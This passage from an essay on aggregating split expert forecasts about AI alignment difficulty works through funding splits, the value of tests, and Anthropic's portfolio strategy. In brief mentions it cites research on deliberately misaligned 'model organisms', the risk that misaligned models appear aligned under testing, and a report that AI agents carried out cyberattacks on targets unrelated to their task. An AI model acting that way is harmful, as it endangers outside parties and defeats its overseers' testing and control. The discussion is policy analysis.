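x₁ = p₁² / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)

For the mixture, the squares are 0.176, 0.026 and 0.176, which gives a split of about 47/7/47. For logarithmic pooling, they are 0.026, 0.46 and 0.026, which gives about 5/90/5. Under logarithmic pooling, 90% of the money would go to the medium agenda, though each camp would give it only 3%.

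The next table shows how much benefit different people would expect from each split. A score of 1 is the benefit of putting the whole budget into the right agenda.

| Split (short/medium/long) | Optimists expect | Pessimists expect | Someone who believes the logarithmic pool expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97/3/0 (the optimists' choice) | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0/3/97 (the pessimists' choice) | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
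| 47/7/47 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5/90/5 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Equal thirds | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Both camps think 47/7/47 is nearly twice as good as 5/90/5, so if either camp is right, a funder who follows the logarithmic pool makes a mistake that everyone on the panel could have predicted. The 5/90/5 split makes sense only if both camps are misreading one quantity whose true value is near 12 years, which is unlikely when they are this far apart. Splitting the money into equal thirds would give 0.58 whatever the probabilities are, only 6% less than the best split under the mixture.

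These results depend on several assumptions, including where the agendas divide. If there were only two agendas, dividing at 12 years, both pooling rules would give each case 50%, and the funder would split the money equally under either rule.

The best split also depends on how quickly returns to funding diminish, and the choice of pooling rule matters more when they diminish slowly. If benefits grow with the logarithm of funding, the best split matches the probabilities, which gives 42/16/42 under one pooling rule and 16/68/16 under the other. If benefits grow almost in proportion to funding (as its 0.8th power), the splits become roughly 50/0/50 and 0/100/0.

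The example also assumes that each agenda is useless outside its own case. That is probably too strict, since *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes later techniques as building on earlier ones. If the medium agenda were half as useful in the other two cases as in its own, the recommended split under the mixture would be 26/49/26. The funder would then give about half the money, as a hedge, to an agenda whose own case has only a 16% chance.

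### When is one number enough?

A decision-maker needs only a single probability for a now-or-never choice with a fixed payoff. Suppose a project costs 40 and returns 100 if an adequate alignment method exists within ten years. The linear pool in Example A gives this a 46% chance, so the expected gain is 6, the same as if every expert had said 46%. The logarithmic pool gives it a 30% chance, for an expected loss of 10, so the funder still has to choose a pooling rule. Once the funder has chosen one, the disagreement has no further effect on the decision.

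The disagreement matters again if the funder can learn something before paying. Suppose a test will show which camp is right, and each result is equally likely. If it favours the optimists, the funder pays 40 for a 90% chance of 100, an expected gain of 50. If it favours the pessimists, the funder keeps the money. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 25. If all the experts had said 46% for the same reasons, there would be no camps to distinguish, and the funder would gain nothing by waiting for this test.

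Real tests are sometimes wrong. If this one identifies the right camp 80% of the time, a result in the optimists' favour raises their weight to 80% and the pooled chance of success to 72%. The opposite result lowers the pooled chance to 20%, and the funder declines.

| Option | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Fund the project now | 6 |
| Wait for a test that is right 80% of the time | 16 |
| Pay 10 now, and the other 30 only if a perfect test favours the optimists | 20 |
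| Wait for a perfect test | 25 |

The funder should wait for the test that is right 80% of the time unless the delay would cost more than about 10. A test that is right less than 57% of the time isn't worth any delay, because the funder would back the project whatever the result.

The funder can also spend part of the budget while waiting. With the three agendas, an 80% test would lead to a split of 89/5/6 or 6/5/89, depending on the result, and about 16% of the budget would go to the same places either way.

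Finding a test that separates the camps is harder. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) points out that if a model appears aligned even on very hard tests, the world might be in a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic ones. Both camps would predict a pass, so passing such a test wouldn't favor either view. The statement calls telling these cases apart nearly impossible with other approaches but "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

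In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger also calls for "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in ways they can check. He thinks researchers can probably use them to study how training on long real-world tasks affects models before the problem appears in ordinary ones. Such experiments could provide evidence on the point that most divides the camps.

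The value of waiting can change as the available tests improve. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

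Others think a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. One of Amodei's proposals would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland's model predicts that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. These forecasts are very uncertain, but if Lifland is right about the years required, neither wait would delay automation enough by itself.

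### Deciding without pooling

A decision-maker can also represent the group's opinion as a set of probabilities instead of a single number, using methods that Elkin and Pettigrew describe. If one person says 20% and another says 40%, the set might be the whole interval from 20% to 40%. In Example A, the interval would run from 2% to 90%. The decision-maker then looks for actions that are acceptable at every probability in the set.

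Sometimes a decision-maker doesn't need to pool divided estimates, because they support the same choice. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. A measure that would reliably prevent this and cost 0.5% of what the disaster would destroy is worth buying on either estimate.

Some sceptics thought that even a 1% risk called for action, and Rosenberg and colleagues quote one who considered the overall risk "far too high considering the stakes". The two groups could therefore support some of the same precautions without settling their disagreement. But they would disagree about a measure that cost 5% of the potential loss, or one that the sceptics thought wouldn't work.

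Keeping the camps' estimates separate also helps rule out bad options. Both camps prefer a 47/7/47 split to 5/90/5. A funder who sees only the logarithmic pool would choose 5/90/5, but one who compares the two splits under each camp's probabilities will reject it.

One objection is that a set of probabilities often leaves the choice undecided. The project that costs 40 has an expected gain of 50 on the optimists' estimate and an expected loss of 38 on the pessimists', so neither funding it nor declining it is best under every probability in the set.

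A common way to break such ties is to choose the option with the least bad worst case, but this can let the most extreme expert determine the decision. Here the pessimists would block the project even if only one expert in a hundred were a pessimist. Elkin and Pettigrew open their survey with three epidemiologists who put the probability of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The interval of their estimates, 20% to 70%, would stay the same if a hundred more experts said 70%.

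One reply is to use a range of weights instead of the full range of opinions. Suppose the decision-maker thinks the optimists in Example A deserve between 30% and 70% of the weight. The chance of success is then between 28% and 64%, so the project is worth funding if it costs less than 28 and not worth funding if it costs more than 64. At a cost of 40, the choice depends on whether the optimists deserve more than 43% of the weight. Using weights also means that a lone extreme expert with a small weight has little influence.

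This approach still requires someone to judge what range of weights to use, but it shows which judgment the decision depends on. If that doesn't settle the choice, the decision-maker can look for an option that limits the loss whichever camp is right, such as paying for the project in stages or dividing the budget equally among the three agendas.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's 2023 statement is a real example of planning without a single estimate. The company thought that alignment could turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible, and described what it would do in three kinds of scenario:

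| Scenario | What the company assumed | What it planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses of AI, and perhaps turn to misuse and disruption of society |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find safe training methods and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI much more capable than people | Collect evidence of this and warn the world against building it |

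The company called this a portfolio approach. Better training methods and better ways of measuring safety would be useful in all three scenarios. In a pessimistic scenario, the failure of the training methods would be a warning, and the measurements could help convince other people. The company expected to move resources as it learned which scenario it was in. It said it should act as though the scenario might still be pessimistic until it had good evidence otherwise.

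The statement gives no probabilities. An Anthropic researcher who was asked about this in the online discussion that followed said views within the company varied but averaged to something close to "a uniform prior over possibilities". The researcher added that a 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying.

The company's research nevertheless focused more on the easier scenarios. The researcher explained that a given amount of work could improve the odds of success more there, perhaps from 20% to 30%, and that simple methods had to exist before anyone could study how they fail.

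Under the funder's formula, a portfolio can lean heavily toward optimistic scenarios even if nobody thinks they are more likely. Suppose the three scenarios are equally likely, but money does twice as much good in the optimistic one. Each scenario's share is proportional to the square of the product of its probability and its productivity, so the optimistic scenario gets about 67% of the money and the other two get about 17% each.

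One commenter in the same discussion objected that work suited to an optimistic scenario can be harmful in a pessimistic one. For example, training the most advanced models is fairly safe if alignment is easy, but very risky if dangerous abilities appear suddenly and nobody can control them.

In the three-agenda example, suppose the short agenda does half as much harm when alignment is hard as it does good when alignment is easy, and the harm grows with funding in the same way as the benefit. The mixture's split then changes from 47/7/47 to 18/10/72. If the harm is as large as the benefit, the short agenda should get nothing. The harm from uncontrolled AI could be much larger than the benefit of slightly better training methods, so the possibility of harm is a serious objection to any portfolio that involves building more capable systems.

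How far it applies to Anthropic depends on how much the company's work adds to the danger. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some safety methods only work on large models, and that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. If so, avoiding those models would also make the pessimistic scenario harder to detect.

The commenter also worried that a uniform prior leaves too much freedom, because the company can answer any objection to its plan by pointing to a different scenario. Publishing the probabilities, and the evidence that would change them, would make that harder.

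Another commenter pointed out that organisations make their decisions separately. If several of them estimate the difficulty of alignment with some random error, the ones that are too optimistic will be the most willing to take risks, even if the estimates are right on average.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei called for the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. This fits Anthropic's 2023 promise to adjust as evidence arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a pause. He believes that people can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

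Amodei also objects to treating AI risk as a dice roll with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. An expert's forecast of catastrophe already includes a guess about future policy, so it can't show how much a particular policy would help. To decide whether to adopt a policy, a decision-maker needs each camp's estimate of the risk with the policy and without it.

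Critics still think Anthropic's plans suit the easier scenarios best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that the company's approach is great for problems that are difficult but within its range, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond that range. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from the company's behaviour that it is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and will then pause to do alignment research. CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed, but thinks it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible.

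Some people who would prefer a long global pause also defend hedging. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues for working as hard as possible toward such a pause while preparing a competent backup. If a pause proves impossible, the companies that take alignment seriously would use whatever lead they have to work on it before their rivals catch up. He objects to giving up this backup for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause. The backup works best if those companies are far ahead, but keeping them ahead may intensify the race, so whether the two plans can coexist depends on the same trade-off as before.

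### What a good report contains

In Example B, the mixture and the logarithmic pool both have a median of 12 years, so a report that gave only the median would hide the difference between 47/7/47 and 5/90/5. A useful report needs at least five things:

| What to report | Example B |
|---|---|
| The event | Years of work until an adequate alignment method exists, with a definition of "adequate", a named judge, and the effort and policies that forecasters should assume |
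| Each camp's distribution | Lognormal, with medians of 3 and 48 years and a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural-log years |
| The weights, and the reason for them | 50% each, because neither camp has a relevant track record |
| The pooling rule and its result | Mixture: 42% for under 6 years, 16% for 6 to 24 and 42% for over 24 |
| The result under at least one other rule | Logarithmic pooling: 16%, 68% and 16% |

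Elkin and Pettigrew note that people pool opinions for different purposes, such as advising a policymaker or revising their own views, and that no single rule suits every purpose. Readers who have each camp's distribution can apply the rule that fits their own.

They can also try other weights. Moving ten percentage points of weight to the optimists changes the mixture's recommended split from 47/7/47 to 65/6/29, so a funder who disagrees even slightly with the analyst's weights could reasonably divide the money quite differently.
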